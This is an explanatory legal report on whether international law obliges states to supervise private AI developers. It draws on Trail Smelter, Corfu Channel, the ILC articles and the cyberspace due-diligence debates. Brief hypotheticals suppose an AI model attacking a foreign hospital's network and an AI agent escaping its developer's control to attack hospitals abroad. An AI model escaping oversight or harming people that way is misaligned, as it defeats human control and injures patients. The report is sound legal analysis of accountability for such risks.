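# Transboundary harm and the duty of states to supervise risky AI development

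## What a state owes other states for private activity on its territory

International law obliges a state to take reasonable care that activities on its territory, including those of private companies and individuals, do not seriously harm other states. The idea goes back at least to the nineteenth century. In 1872 the Alabama arbitration, between the United States and Britain, recognised that a neutral state must use due diligence in meeting its obligations during a war. The Trail Smelter arbitration (1938 and 1941), over fumes that drifted from a Canadian smelter into the United States, applied the idea to cross-border pollution. The Corfu Channel judgment (1949), over mines in Albanian waters, gave it perhaps its best-known wording. Governments have since written versions of it into treaties on nuclear accidents, space objects, shared rivers and hazardous waste.

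Private firms build most of the leading AI models, and some of the harms people fear from these models would cross borders. Someone might use a model to engineer a pathogen or break into computer systems on a large scale, or an autonomous system might escape its developer's control and do unintended damage. No court has decided what a state that hosts such a firm owes other states. Lawyers who think it owes them something argue by analogy, mostly with pollution.

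Suppose a private laboratory in state A releases a model, and the model disables a hospital's network in state B. The hospital turns patients away, and B's government holds A's government responsible. Whether B is right to do so depends on a few legal distinctions.

### Where the rules come from

Most international law comes from treaties and custom. A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that join it. Customary international law is unwritten and binds states because they follow a general practice and accept it as law. Unless states A and B had a treaty on the point, B would have to rely on custom, which is harder to prove because someone has to gather evidence of the practice and show that states regard it as binding.

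The International Law Commission does much of that gathering. The UN General Assembly elects its members, who are jurists, to write down existing international law and propose improvements to it. In 2001 the Commission finished two relevant sets of articles, the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (the 2001 State Responsibility Articles) and the *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (the 2001 Prevention Articles).

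The Prevention Articles contain primary rules, which set out what a state must do. The State Responsibility Articles contain secondary rules, which determine when a state has broken an obligation, what it then owes, and who may complain. The Commission deliberately left the content of the obligations out of the secondary rules. State B therefore could not win on the State Responsibility Articles alone and would first have to point to a duty from another source.

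Neither set is a treaty, so an individual article binds states only so far as it reflects custom, and the evidence for that is stronger for some articles than for others. In 1999 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, described the rule that a state answers for the conduct of its own organs as customary, and referred to the Commission's draft. Pemmaraju (2023), who steered the drafting of the Prevention Articles from 1997, reports in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the Commission drafted them as a framework convention of 19 articles, but the General Assembly "took note" of them. As of July 2015, the International Law Commission's web page on the topic, *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, listed no treaty based on them. Their core idea has stronger legal support, at least for the environment,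 because the Commission could cite an ICJ opinion on nuclear weapons that had already confirmed it as part of international law.

That ICJ text was an advisory opinion, a court's answer to a legal question from a body entitled to ask one. An advisory opinion does not bind states as a judgment binds the parties to a case, but it carries weight because it gives the court's view of the law. Much of the judicial material on a state's duty of care now comes from three climate advisory opinions, issued by the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (2024), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights (2025) and the ICJ (2025). All three concern greenhouse gases, so applying them to AI means extending them.

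### The laboratory's act and the state's failure

Under article 2 of the State Responsibility Articles, a state bringing a claim against another must establish that the conduct it complains of was the other state's own (attribution), and that this conduct breached an obligation binding on the other state at the time. Conduct includes omissions, and the International Law Commission observed that states have based claims on them at least as often as on positive acts.

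A private firm's conduct is normally not treated as the state's own. A state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, including the legislature, the courts and local authorities, and of people who act on the instructions of those organs or under their direction or control. In theory, the law could make a state responsible for everything its nationals and companies do. The Commission's reasons for the narrower rule were to confine responsibility to the state as an organisation and to respect the autonomy of people who act on their own account.

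"Control" is hard to prove. In 1986 the ICJ considered the contras, a rebel force that the United States supported against the government of Nicaragua. It held that heavy subsidies and a high degree of dependence did not make the rebels' abuses American acts. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. An international criminal tribunal later applied a looser test of "overall control" in the Tadić case, but the Commission pointed out that the tribunal was dealing with the guilt of individuals and the law of armed conflict, not state responsibility. Similarly, even a state-owned company's conduct is not the state's unless the company exercises public powers or the state uses its ownership to bring about the particular result.

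By the same reasoning, tax relief for data centres or a defence contract would not make the laboratory's model an instrument of state A. But if A's intelligence service ordered the attack on the hospital, the attack would be A's own act.

Without evidence of such an order, B can attribute the damage to the laboratory and base its complaint on the conduct of A's officials. For example, A's regulator may have seen test results in which the model broke into hospital systems, and let the release go ahead despite having the power to delay it. Because the regulator is a state organ, its inaction counts as A's, and B need not prove that A controlled the laboratory. B must still show that A had a duty to act.

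The Commission gives the example of private individuals seizing an embassy. The host state is not responsible, as such, for their acts, but it is responsible if it fails to take the necessary steps to protect the embassy or to regain control of it. In its 1980 judgment on the American embassy in Tehran, the ICJ held Iran responsible for the "inaction" of its authorities when militants took the embassy. It then treated the continued occupation as Iran's own act, because the government had approved it and decided to prolong it.

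A closer parallel to AI is the 1986 industrial accident in which pollution from the Swiss chemical company Sandoz reached the Rhine. In the dispute with Germany that followed, the Swiss government acknowledged responsibility for failing to prevent the accident by regulating the industry adequately. The International Law Commission cites this in support of the duty, though its sources are newspaper reports and a journal article, and one government's acknowledgement carries much less weight than a ruling. The ICJ has since stated the point more generally in its climate opinion, which Ridings (2025) quoted in *Due Diligence in International Law*, a talk to government legal advisers at the Council of Europe. The Court said that a state may be responsible where it has not taken the regulatory and legislative measures necessary to limit the emissions of private actors under its jurisdiction.

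State A could not defend itself by pointing to a gap in its own laws, because under article 3 of the State Responsibility Articles, domestic law does not excuse a breach of international law. If international law required A to have the power to stop the release, A could not excuse its failure by saying that its regulator lacked that power.

### No-harm rule, duty of prevention, due diligence

Three terms recur in any argument about what A should have done, and writers often use them as if they were interchangeable.

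The basic obligation is the **no-harm rule**, under which a state may not cause serious harm to other states or allow such harm from its territory. Governments endorsed an environmental version in the 1972 Stockholm Declaration, which pairs each state's right to exploit its own resources with a responsibility not to damage the environment of other states.

For risky activities, the rule takes the form of a **duty of prevention**, which requires the state to act before harm occurs. Under article 3 of the Prevention Articles, the state of origin, meaning the state on whose territory or under whose jurisdiction or control the activity takes place, must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant transboundary harm, or at least to minimise the risk of it. "Significant" harm is more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial. It is disputed whether the articles cover AI,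 because the Commission limited them to harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences.

**Due diligence** is the standard of reasonable care by which a court would judge state A's efforts. State B invokes the duty of prevention if it asks why A did nothing before the release, but a dispute over whether six weeks of testing by the regulator was enough would be about due diligence.

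The duty of prevention does not outlaw the activity. The Prevention Articles came out of a topic the Commission opened in 1978 on activities that international law permits but that may still injure other states. This topic was separate from the Commission's work on responsibility for wrongful acts, which began in 1955. A state that might be harmed can insist on precautions and consultation, but it cannot veto the activity. If State A neglects its precautions, the neglect may be wrongful even though the laboratory's work remains lawful. State B would therefore not have to claim that building powerful AI models is illegal, and the Prevention Articles would not support that claim.

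This report-wide vocabulary is tidier than actual usage.

Ridings noted that states used the terms inconsistently in their submissions to the ICJ on climate change. Due diligence in particular has more than one meaning. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), lists three: a principle of international law, a free-standing obligation, and a standard of conduct attached to another duty.

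If due diligence is only a standard, B needs a separate duty to attach it to, and the best-established candidate concerns the environment. If it is a duty in its own right, B could start from the Corfu Channel judgment, under which a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. B would then have to identify a right that the attack violated and show what A knew. Many governments use the Corfu Channel wording when they explain how international law applies to cyberspace, though they disagree on whether the rule binds them there. The Commission made due diligence a separate topic in 2025 and put Ridings in charge of it. In her first report, of April 2026, she acknowledges that the legal character of due diligence is unclear.

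### Effort and outcome

An obligation of result requires a state to achieve an outcome. If a treaty obliges its parties to enact a uniform law, a party that has not enacted it is in breach, even if its government tried. An obligation of conduct requires a state to try to achieve an outcome. For example, the European Court of Human Rights held in 1988, in a case about demonstrations in Austria, that a state must take reasonable measures to let a lawful demonstration proceed peacefully but cannot guarantee that it will.

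The duty of prevention is an obligation of conduct. The International Law Commission wrote in its commentary to article 3 that due diligence does not guarantee that significant harm will never occur, and Pemmaraju concludes from this that a state which has taken due care is not responsible for harm that happens anyway. The damage to the hospital would therefore not prove B's case. If A's regulator had tested the model competently, ordered repairs and checked that the laboratory made them, A would probably have complied even though the hospital's network went down.

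Classifying an obligation as one of conduct or of result settles less than one might expect. In the Colozza case of 1985, the European Court of Human Rights treated the right to be present at one's trial as an obligation of result, but still examined what more Italy could have done when deciding whether it had breached that obligation. An obligation of conduct, in turn, does not let a government decide for itself how hard to try. Ridings recalled that due diligence once had a reputation as "soft law" because it varies so much with circumstances. The ICJ held in its climate opinion that the content of due diligence should be determined objectively, and that it includes vigilance in enforcing rules as well as adopting them.

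B would not have to show that A intended to harm it, because intent is relevant only if the particular obligation makes it so. The evidence would mostly concern what A's agencies knew about the model, what powers they had, and what they did with those powers.

### What state B would have to show

A claim over the hospital would depend on roughly the following questions. If it fails on an early one, the later ones usually don't matter.

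1. Whose conduct is B complaining about? If A directed the attack, the attack is A's act. Otherwise B must point to something that A's own authorities did or failed to do.
2. What duty did A owe, and does it reach beyond the environment to harm from an AI model?
3. Is a disabled hospital network the right kind of harm, and is it grave enough?
4. Did A's government know of the risk? If not, ought it to have known? Lawyers call the latter constructive knowledge.
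5. What would a reasonably careful government have done to supervise the laboratory, assess the risk and warn B, and where did A fall short of that?
6. When did the breach occur: when the network failed, or already when A neglected its precautions?
7. How much of the harm is A's to answer for, if the laboratory trained the model in A, ran it on servers in a third state, and sold it to a user in a fourth?
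8. Which court, if any, can hear the claim, and what can B ask for?

If A took due care, B's claim for breach fails at the fifth question, and any compensation for the hospital would need a different legal basis.

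## What Trail Smelter and Corfu Channel decided

During the American Civil War, private British shipyards built cruisers for the Confederacy, including the *Alabama*, and the British government failed to stop them leaving port. In 1872 arbitrators in Geneva awarded the United States $15.5 million because Britain had not used due diligence. They held that a neutral government's care must be proportionate to the danger its carelessness would create for the warring parties, and that Britain could not use the weakness of its own laws as a defense. The two governments had agreed to the due diligence standard in an 1871 treaty, so the award is better evidence of what the standard requires than of whether customary international law imposes it. The other precursor, the Island of Palmas arbitration (1928), concerned whether the United States or the Netherlands owned a small island near the Philippines.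 The arbitrator, Max Huber, observed that a state with exclusive authority over its territory also has a duty to protect the rights of other states there. He was explaining what sovereignty involves and did not have to decide whether any state had broken that duty.

### Trail Smelter: the dispute and the damages

A private firm, the Consolidated Mining and Smelting Company of Canada, ran a zinc and lead smelter at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles north of the United States border. According to the arbitrators' two awards in Trans-Lex's *Trail smelter case (United States, Canada)* (1952), the company raised two stacks to 409 feet in 1925 and 1927 and greatly increased production. By 1930 the plant was emitting about 10,000 tons of sulphur a month, roughly twice the 1924 figure. Sulphur dioxide drifted down the Columbia River valley into Washington State and damaged crops and trees.

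A farmer named J. H. Stroh made the first formal complaint in 1926. The company investigated, concluded that its fumes were doing damage, and paid some farmers. These settlements stopped after August 1928, when local people formed an association whose members could not settle without its board's consent. By then the two governments were involved. In 1931 the International Joint Commission, which the two countries had created under a 1909 treaty on boundary waters, recommended a payment of $350,000 for all damage up to the start of 1932. It also recommended equipment to capture some of the sulphur. Emissions fell to 3,400 tons a month in 1932, partly because business was bad, but rose again to 6,800 by 1935.

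The United States complained again, and in April 1935 the governments signed a convention that sent the dispute to three arbitrators: an American, a Canadian and a Belgian chairman. Canada agreed to pay the $350,000. The arbitrators had to decide whether the smelter had done further damage since 1932 and, if so, what Canada owed for it. They also had to decide whether the smelter should have to refrain from causing damage in future, what operating regime it should follow, and whether their decisions on those two points called for any compensation.

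The United States claimed about $2.1 million, including interest. In April 1938 the tribunal awarded $78,000, of which $16,000 was for timberland and the rest for other land. Once the United States had proved that damage existed, the tribunal accepted a reasonable estimate of the amount, because damage from fumes could not be measured exactly. But it refused to compensate local businesses whose customers had become poorer, calling this loss too "indirect, remote, and uncertain". The Joint Commission had also declined to compensate lost trade and lost taxes, according to the headnote in the United Nations reprint of its 1931 report.

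### The 1941 principle

The tribunal gave its final decision in March 1941. In the passage that lawyers quote, it held that no state has the right to "use or permit the use of its territory" so as to cause injury by fumes in another state, or to people or property there. The rule applies only when the case is "of serious consequence" and "clear and convincing evidence" establishes the injury.

The word "permit" extended the rule to the conduct of a private company. The tribunal held Canada "responsible in international law for the conduct of the Trail Smelter" without finding that Canada had run or directed it, and said that the Canadian government had a duty to see that the plant complied. This wording is rather loose by the standards of the later State Responsibility Articles, and a lawyer today would separate the company's conduct from Canada's failure to control it.

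The award is also an odd early example of due diligence, though people sometimes cite it as one, because it imposed something closer to an obligation of result. The tribunal required the smelter to cause no fume damage for which one private person could recover from another in an American court, and didn't ask whether Canadian officials had supervised the plant with reasonable care. If such damage occurred even though the smelter had followed all the rules, the United States was still to receive an indemnity, once the two governments had agreed on arrangements for claims. The International Law Commission's later duty of prevention is milder, because a careful state is not in breach if harm happens anyway.

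### How the tribunal ran a smelter

The tribunal spent three growing seasons studying how the fumes travelled before it fixed a permanent regime. Two technical consultants, Reginald Dean and Robert Swain, directed a meteorologist and other staff who took measurements from balloons, aeroplanes and ground stations. They found, for example, that in summer the gas tended to collect high in the valley overnight and come down around nine or ten in the morning, when the sun warmed the ground. The smelter could therefore prevent much of the harm by cutting emissions in the early hours. The tribunal found no damage between October 1937 and October 1940.

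The permanent regime set a maximum hourly emission, which varied with the season, wind and air turbulence. Three automatic recorders measured sulphur dioxide between the plant and Northport, Washington. The company had to cut its emissions by four tons of sulphur an hour if the wind was unfavourable and the recorder nearest the smelter showed 0.3 parts per million for two consecutive twenty-minute periods in the growing season. If turbulence was also bad, it had to stop emitting. Both governments received monthly summaries, and investigators from either could inspect the plant. From the end of 1942, either government could request a change, and if the other refused, scientists would decide.

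The company had to emit less than the limit allowed where prudent operation required it. Weeks after the decision, Dean and Swain pointed out that a literal reading of the limits would often close the whole smelter, since small amounts of gas escaped from its other operations. The arbitrators confirmed that the limits applied only to the roasting plants.

This regime is probably the most useful part of the case for thinking about AI. The arbitrators wanted to prevent damage without "unreasonably restricting the output of the plant", and they used measurements, triggers and inspection to do it. State A and state B could agree on something similar for the laboratory whose model disabled the hospital. The laboratory would test each new model for its ability to break into computer networks, and if the result was above an agreed level, it would have to fix the problem before releasing the model.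 B's inspectors would see the test records.

A similar regime for AI would be harder to run than the one at Trail. That regime dealt with one gas from one plant, and the consultants had years of readings. Test results are a less reliable guide to what an AI model will do once many people use it. The smelter could also reduce its emissions within the hour, whereas a laboratory that has published a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, cannot take them back. The tribunal could learn by trial and error because its mistakes would lead to some scorched fields and further compensation. A similar trial period would be reckless for a model that might help someone make a pathogen.

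The arbitrators could impose limits on the smelter because both governments had asked them to, but nothing in the award gives B a right to inspect a laboratory in A without A's agreement.

### Corfu Channel: the mines

On 22 October 1946, two British cruisers and two destroyers sailed north through the channel between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. According to the International Court of Justice's judgment, *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), the destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine outside the Bay of Saranda, in Albanian waters. The other destroyer, *Volage*, struck another while towing *Saumarez*. Britain put the toll at 44 dead and 42 injured. Three weeks later, British minesweepers swept the channel and cut 22 moored mines loose.

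Britain alleged that Albania had laid the minefield or connived with whoever did. It called a former Yugoslav naval officer to support the theory that Yugoslav ships had laid the mines, but the Court did not find collusion proved and never established who had laid them. Britain also argued that Albania at least knew the mines were there, and the Court held Albania responsible on this basis by 11 votes to 5, according to the International Court of Justice's summary, *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949).

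### How the Court found that Albania knew

The Court refused to presume that Albania knew of the mines just because they lay in its waters. It said that a state's control of its territory does not by itself show that the state knew, or ought to have known, of an unlawful act there, and does not shift the burden of proof. The judges did not explain this at length, but the opposite rule would require a government to disprove knowledge of everything that anyone managed to hide from it.

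However, the Court held that a government could not end the matter by claiming ignorance. A state may have to explain what happened on its territory and, up to a point, how it used the means it had to find out. Because a state that controls its territory can keep others out, the victim often cannot get direct evidence, so the Court allowed "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". The inferences still had to leave no room for reasonable doubt.

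Two groups of facts satisfied the Court. The first was Albania's behaviour. Albania had watched the channel closely since at least May 1946, when its coastal guns fired towards two British cruisers. After the explosions it protested strongly about the British navy's activities but not about the unknown party that had mined its waters, and it opened no judicial investigation.

The second group of facts concerned whether anyone on the shore could have seen the mines being laid. Two of the three naval officers the Court had appointed as experts, a Swede and a Dutchman, went to Saranda to test this. The experts concluded that lookouts with binoculars at three points on the coast must have noticed the operation in normal weather. Taking both groups together, the Court found that nobody could have laid the minefield without the Albanian government's knowledge.

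*Corfu Channel Case*, an editorial comment in a law journal, argued that the more relaxed approach to evidence had "the practical effect of shifting the burden of proof". This is partly right, because once Britain had shown that the channel was closely watched, Albania needed a good explanation and did not have one. But Britain still had to prove that the channel was watched, that the mines had been laid recently, and that the minelaying could be seen from the shore. If the minefield had been out of sight of the coast, Britain might well have lost.

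### What Albania failed to do

The Court faulted Albania for failing to notify shipping in general that the minefield existed and to warn the approaching British ships, according to the extract in IILJ's *Summary of and extract from Corfu Channel Case United Kingdom v. Albania* (2016). It based these duties on basic humanity, the freedom of shipping, and the rule that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate other states' rights. It did not base them on the 1907 Hague Convention on mines, which applies in wartime. Whether the rule about the use of territory is now a general duty that covers AI is a separate and disputed question.

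Albania had no excuse even if someone had laid the mines only the night before, because it still had time to warn the ships. An Albanian lookout reported them at about one o'clock, almost two hours before the first explosion.

At a hearing in November 1949 Britain asked the International Court of Justice (1949) for £843,947: £700,087 for *Saumarez*, £93,812 for *Volage* and £50,048 for the deaths and injuries. Albania, which denied that the Court had power to fix the amount, did not attend. In December the Court awarded Britain the full sum. In March 1950 a minister told the House of Commons that the government still intended to discuss payment with Albania (Hansard 1950).

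Britain lost on one point, because the Court held unanimously that it had violated Albanian sovereignty by sweeping the channel for mines in November against Albania's wishes. Britain had argued, among other things, that it needed to secure the evidence. UNEP, the UN's environment programme, includes this holding in its summary of the case.

### State B's evidence problem

State B would be in much the same position as Britain, because the laboratory's test logs and its correspondence with the regulator are in A, and A can refuse to hand them over. Under the Corfu approach, B could build its case from facts it can reach. It might show that A's regulator had tested the model before release, that officials had spoken publicly about its ability to attack networks, and that A opened no investigation after the hospital went down. B would weaken its position if it broke into the laboratory's servers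 to copy the logs, because A could compare this with the British minesweeping.

The inference would usually be harder to draw than in 1949. Albania's coastguards could have seen the mines being laid by watching the sea, but a regulator cannot learn what a model can do by watching the laboratory from outside. The laboratory itself may not know until it runs the right test. B would therefore need evidence that people in the laboratory knew of the danger and that this information, or a clear sign of it, had reached the government.

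Albania's vigilance also counted against it. If A tests models carefully, it creates records that help B prove knowledge, while a government that never tests creates few such records. If responsibility depended only on actual knowledge, governments would have an incentive not to test. This is one reason the later standards of what a state ought to know matter so much.

### Did Canada's consent decide the case?

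Lawyers questioned these precedents long before anyone applied them to AI. A 1975 memorandum published by ILSA, the International Law Students Association, for a mock trial about pollution lists several objections to Trail Smelter. The first is that Canada had already accepted liability in the 1935 convention. If so, the tribunal did not need its famous principle to reach its result, and the principle carries less weight.

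As far as the $78,000 is concerned, I think the objection succeeds.

In 1938 the Trail Smelter tribunal said that Canada had "assumed by the Convention an international responsibility" for the damage. It declined to decide whether the smelter's fumes had also violated American sovereignty under general international law.

The 1941 ruling, by contrast, decided whether the smelter should have to refrain from causing damage in future, which the convention had left to the tribunal. The arbitrators repeated their earlier description of the dispute almost word for word but dropped the clause about Canada's assumed responsibility. They then said that Canada had its duty "apart from the undertakings in the Convention". So they meant to state a rule that would bind Canada even without the convention. But Canada did not dispute the general principle, and the ruling is weaker because nobody argued against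 it.

### The American cases

The tribunal took most of its law from the United States Supreme Court. In *The Trail Smelter Case*, a history of the dispute, Murray notes that this was the first air pollution case before an international tribunal and that the issue had no precedent in international law. The arbitrators also looked for an international decision on water pollution and found none.

The tribunal had a reasonable defence for borrowing from American law. The convention required it to apply that law alongside international law, and the cases it chose were mostly disputes between American states, in which one government complained about pollution from another's territory. It also borrowed only on points where international law had no contrary rule. But American states, unlike countries, share a constitution and a supreme court. The tribunal's claim in 1941 that American law on the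 subject matched international law had thin support, since it rested on general statements by scholars and on decisions about other matters, including the Alabama case. The principle has stronger support today because governments and courts have since adopted versions of it, mainly for the environment.

The two qualifiers come from American cases, which matters for AI. In one, New York tried to stop a New Jersey sewage scheme that it expected to pollute New York Bay. Some experts predicted offensive smells and deposits, but others, whom the Supreme Court considered equally reliable, expected the water to be clean enough. New York lost for lack of proof. If a court applied the same standard to a model that had not yet caused harm, B would probably lose whenever respected experts disagreed about the danger, as they often do about AI.

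The tribunal also cited a Swiss case in which the canton of Soleure complained about a shooting range across its border in Argovia. The Swiss court stopped the shooting, then allowed it to resume after improvements, and said demanding the end of all danger went too far. A could use this to argue that it need not make its laboratories perfectly safe.

### A minefield is not a model

Corfu Channel concerned an existing hazard in a known place, and Albania knew about it. Albania could have prevented the deaths with a radio message or a signal from the shore. By contrast, an AI model's dangers may be uncertain when it is released, copies may run in many countries, and a warning may be of little use if nobody knows how to respond. The harm in Corfu Channel also did not cross a border, since the British ships were in Albanian waters when they hit the mines.

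In Corfu Channel, the Court spoke of the rights of other states and did not limit these to rights on those states' own territory. A could not have known which hospital the model would attack, but this matters little because Albania owed a warning to shipping in general as well as to the approaching ships.

The rest of the objection depends on when B says that A should have acted. Suppose the laboratory tells A's government that an AI agent has escaped its control and is attacking hospital networks abroad, and the government says nothing for two days. That is fairly close to Corfu, so B could rely on the judgment with some confidence. B could rely on it much less if the complaint is that A should have tested the model before release and discovered the danger, because the Court did not say that Albania had to search its waters for mines.

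## Whether the duty extends beyond the environment to AI

State B can use Corfu Channel against state A only if the judgment laid down a rule for harm in general. Its wording is broad, since it refers to the rights of other states without saying which ones. But most of the detailed law since 1949 concerns the environment, and a model that disables a hospital's network causes no environmental harm. The 2001 Prevention Articles do not help B much because they are limited to physical consequences. B therefore needs a wider rule, and lawyers disagree about whether one exists.

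### A duty covering every kind of harm

The broadest view derives the duty from sovereignty, as Huber did in the Island of Palmas case. Because states cannot enter each other's territory to deal with dangers there, no state may let a danger in its own territory injure another. The ICJ stated this in Corfu Channel as an obligation of every state. UNIDIR points out that the Court applied the same reasoning to Iran in the Tehran embassy case, where the authorities knew of the harm and could act. Neither ICJ case was about the environment. Supporters conclude that the environmental rule is just one application of a general duty, and that a new technology such as AI doesn't need its own rule.

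The ICJ's 2025 climate opinion gives some support to the view that the duty extends beyond the environment. Ridings (2026), in *Due Diligence at a Crossroads*, a lecture at Cambridge, noted that the Court placed the duty to prevent environmental harm within the no-harm principle as Corfu Channel expressed it. If the environmental duty is part of a broader principle, that principle presumably exists. However, the Court did not say whether states must also prevent other kinds of harm. Ridings left open whether the Court had prepared the way for a general duty or had confined due diligence to a standard of conduct.

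Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*, told his colleagues on the International Law Commission that several states had argued for a broad version of due diligence in the climate proceedings. It extends beyond environmental harm, has no minimum threshold of significance, and includes the duty of prevention. These arguments are evidence of what those states accept as law, but the case was about greenhouse gases, and a state that wanted strict duties for large emitters had a reason to describe due diligence broadly.

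B would have difficulty naming the right that A allowed the laboratory to violate. If states have a duty not to harm the rights of other states, Ridings lists as unresolved which rights trigger it. In Corfu Channel the right was easy to identify, because British ships had a right to pass through the strait. B would probably invoke its sovereignty, but sovereignty mainly protects a state against other states, and the laboratory is a private firm.

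One way to avoid this problem is to ask whether the attack would have been unlawful if A had carried it out itself. If the target was a public hospital, it probably would have been, since many governments would regard a foreign state's attack on the hospital's network as a violation of sovereignty. The test would not help B if the model put B's translators out of work, because A is free to compete with them.

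Some versions of the duty avoid the problem by protecting more than rights. The United Nations' 2024 syllabus for the Commission's project refers to the "rights and interests" of other states and presents Corfu Channel as an expression of that idea. A duty that covered interests would reach many more of the harms people fear from AI. But the Corfu formula mentions only rights, and a duty to protect every interest of every other state would make much ordinary trade unlawful.

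### Due diligence as part of another rule

McDonald (2019), then an assistant legal adviser at the British Foreign Office, took a much narrower view. He argued that a rule of international law may require due diligence, but that a lawyer can tell only by examining the rule itself. One of his examples is a treaty provision that may require its parties, expressly or by implication, to do some fact-finding. How much is enough depends on the provision.

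If he is right, B cannot apply the courts' standard of care for pollution to software. It would first have to find a treaty or customary rule that covers what the laboratory did.

Much recent usage fits this view. The ICJ's climate opinion calls due diligence a "standard of conduct", and Ridings says scholars have moved towards that description over the last several decades. The Institut de Droit International (2025), an association of international lawyers, used the same structure in its resolution on the environment of areas beyond national jurisdiction. Article 2 obliges states to prevent harm there, and article 3 requires due diligence in performing that obligation. Kulesza considers due diligence well recognised in international law and calls it a "deliberately flexible" standard.

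But someone could accept everything McDonald says about due diligence and still believe that the no-harm rule covers AI. The Corfu Channel obligation about the use of territory is a rule in its own right, whatever one calls the standard of care that goes with it. To exclude AI, McDonald would need a further argument that the Corfu rule is narrow, for instance that it covers only known dangers of a kind that states have already accepted they must control.

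### A patchwork of protective duties

Antonio Coco and Talita Dias (2021) asked which existing duties require a state to protect others from digital harm. They thought the argument over whether states had agreed to a rule called "cyber due diligence" had become a distraction. People in that argument assumed that without such a rule, states had no duty to be careful online.

Coco and Dias found several duties in international law that require states to take reasonable care. The Corfu Channel duty and the no-harm rule protect other states. Human rights law requires governments to protect people from private wrongdoers as well as from officials, and humanitarian law requires states to ensure respect for the laws of war. Coco and Dias argued that these duties apply to new technology by default, since none of them depends on the tools someone uses. Together, the duties cover most digital harm.

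This is probably the most useful approach for B's lawyers, who could plead several duties at once without having to win a theoretical argument about any of them. Its weakness is that the two duties that would help B most, the Corfu duty and the no-harm rule, are the ones whose reach is in dispute. If a court rejected both, B would be left mainly with human rights law, since humanitarian law is relevant only if there is an armed conflict.

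A has duties to patients in its own hospitals, but it is less clear that it has any to patients in B. Oyarzábal says that human rights bodies increasingly require states to regulate companies to prevent violations abroad, and that the Inter-American Court has expanded its notion of effective control. He also says the legal basis is unsettled, because the requirement may be a due diligence obligation of the state itself or may involve the separate rules on helping another to commit a wrong. Even if A does have duties to patients in B, human rights law protects people, so it would help B more with a claim over patients who died than with one over the cost of repairing the network.

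### The argument over cyberspace

Governments have spent more than a decade discussing what a state must do when someone uses computers on its territory to harm another state. Those discussions are the closest existing test of whether the duty extends to AI.

In 2015 a group of governmental experts at the UN agreed that states "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts" involving information technology. The wording resembles that of the Corfu Channel judgment, but "should" replaces the language of obligation, and the group called the norm voluntary. According to UNIDIR, a second group explained in 2021 that the norm applies only if a state is aware of the wrongful act or has received notice of it in good faith. The state is then expected to take appropriate, reasonably available and feasible steps to detect, investigate and stop the act. It does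 not have to monitor everything that happens on its networks.

Even if this norm were binding, it would cover only part of B's complaint. If B notified A that a model running on A's servers was attacking the hospital, A would have to respond. But the norm would not have required A to do anything while the laboratory was still training and testing the model, because no attack was under way. The 2015 list includes another voluntary norm, against the spread of malicious computer tools, which is more relevant to the decision to release a model.

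Several governments say that due diligence in cyberspace is already law. The Netherlands told its parliament in 2019 that it regards due diligence as an obligation in its own right, though it acknowledged that not all countries agree. Japan took the same side in 2021, arguing that it is often hard to prove a state was behind a cyber operation, and that a duty of care lets the victim hold the territorial state responsible without that proof. This argument applies at least as well to AI, where an attack may come from a private firm's model that no government directed.

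The United States disagrees, saying in its 2021 submission to the UN experts that it had not identified the state practice and legal conviction that would make due diligence a general obligation under international law. The United Kingdom took a narrower position that year, saying that because states had described the 2015 norm as non-binding, there was not yet enough practice to establish a specific customary rule for cyberspace. Israel's deputy attorney general, Roy Schöndorf, said in 2020 that national computer emergency teams exchange information and help each other with incidents, but do so voluntarily. He had not seen widespread practice beyond this, and certainly none that states followed because they thought the law required it.

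The British argument is the easiest to answer, because a government can endorse a voluntary norm and also have a binding duty on the same subject, as companies do when they sign a code of conduct that overlaps with the law. The American and Israeli objection is more serious. Customary law requires practice as well as statements, and much of the evidence for a binding duty consists of governments saying what they think the law is.

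Canada's position is less clear. Digital Watch, which follows digital policy negotiations, reported that the European Union, Switzerland, Canada and others were disappointed with a late draft of the final report of a UN working group on cybersecurity. They thought it did not adequately reflect the group's discussions of due diligence and other legal subjects. This does not show that Canada agrees with the Netherlands, because a government can want more about due diligence in a UN report without believing that states are legally bound to exercise it.

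The working group adopted its report in July 2025 after intense negotiations, according to Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism*. The argument has since moved to the new body. Switzerland spoke there for 33 states that wanted to clarify how international law applies to conduct in cyberspace, according to a United Nations transcript. The group included Canada, Brazil, Egypt, France and Germany. The United States, the United Kingdom and Israel were not part of it, although a state may stay out of a joint statement for many reasons.

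The American position is especially important for AI because many of the leading developers are in the United States. The ICJ said in 1969 that the practice behind a new customary rule should include that of states whose interests are specially affected, and a state that hosts the main AI firms has a good claim to be one. A customary rule also generally does not bind a state that objected clearly and consistently while the rule was forming. If the duty has to develop separately for AI, American objections could slow its development or exempt the United States. These objections would matter less if Corfu Channel had already established a general duty in 1949, because a state cannot usually opt out of an existing rule by objecting when a new technology arrives.

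### The Commission's work on due diligence

The International Law Commission may eventually clarify this. It added due diligence to its long-term programme in 2024 and decided on 30 May 2025 to begin work on the topic. The General Assembly took note of the decision in December 2025. Oyarzábal dates Ridings's first report to 4 March 2026, although UNIDIR describes it as an April report.

The report is preliminary. According to the Commission's guide to the topic, Ridings reviews what governments have said about the project, the Commission's earlier work, and the material on due diligence since the late nineteenth century. She then identifies the questions to examine and discusses the form the final product might take.

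A study group of the International Law Association, a body of international lawyers, set out to find how far the different fields of international law share an understanding of due diligence (French and Stephens, 2014, *ILA Study Group on Due Diligence in International Law First Report*). Oyarzábal says the group ended without finding a workable way to compare the fields. The Commission faces much the same problem, though it may do better.

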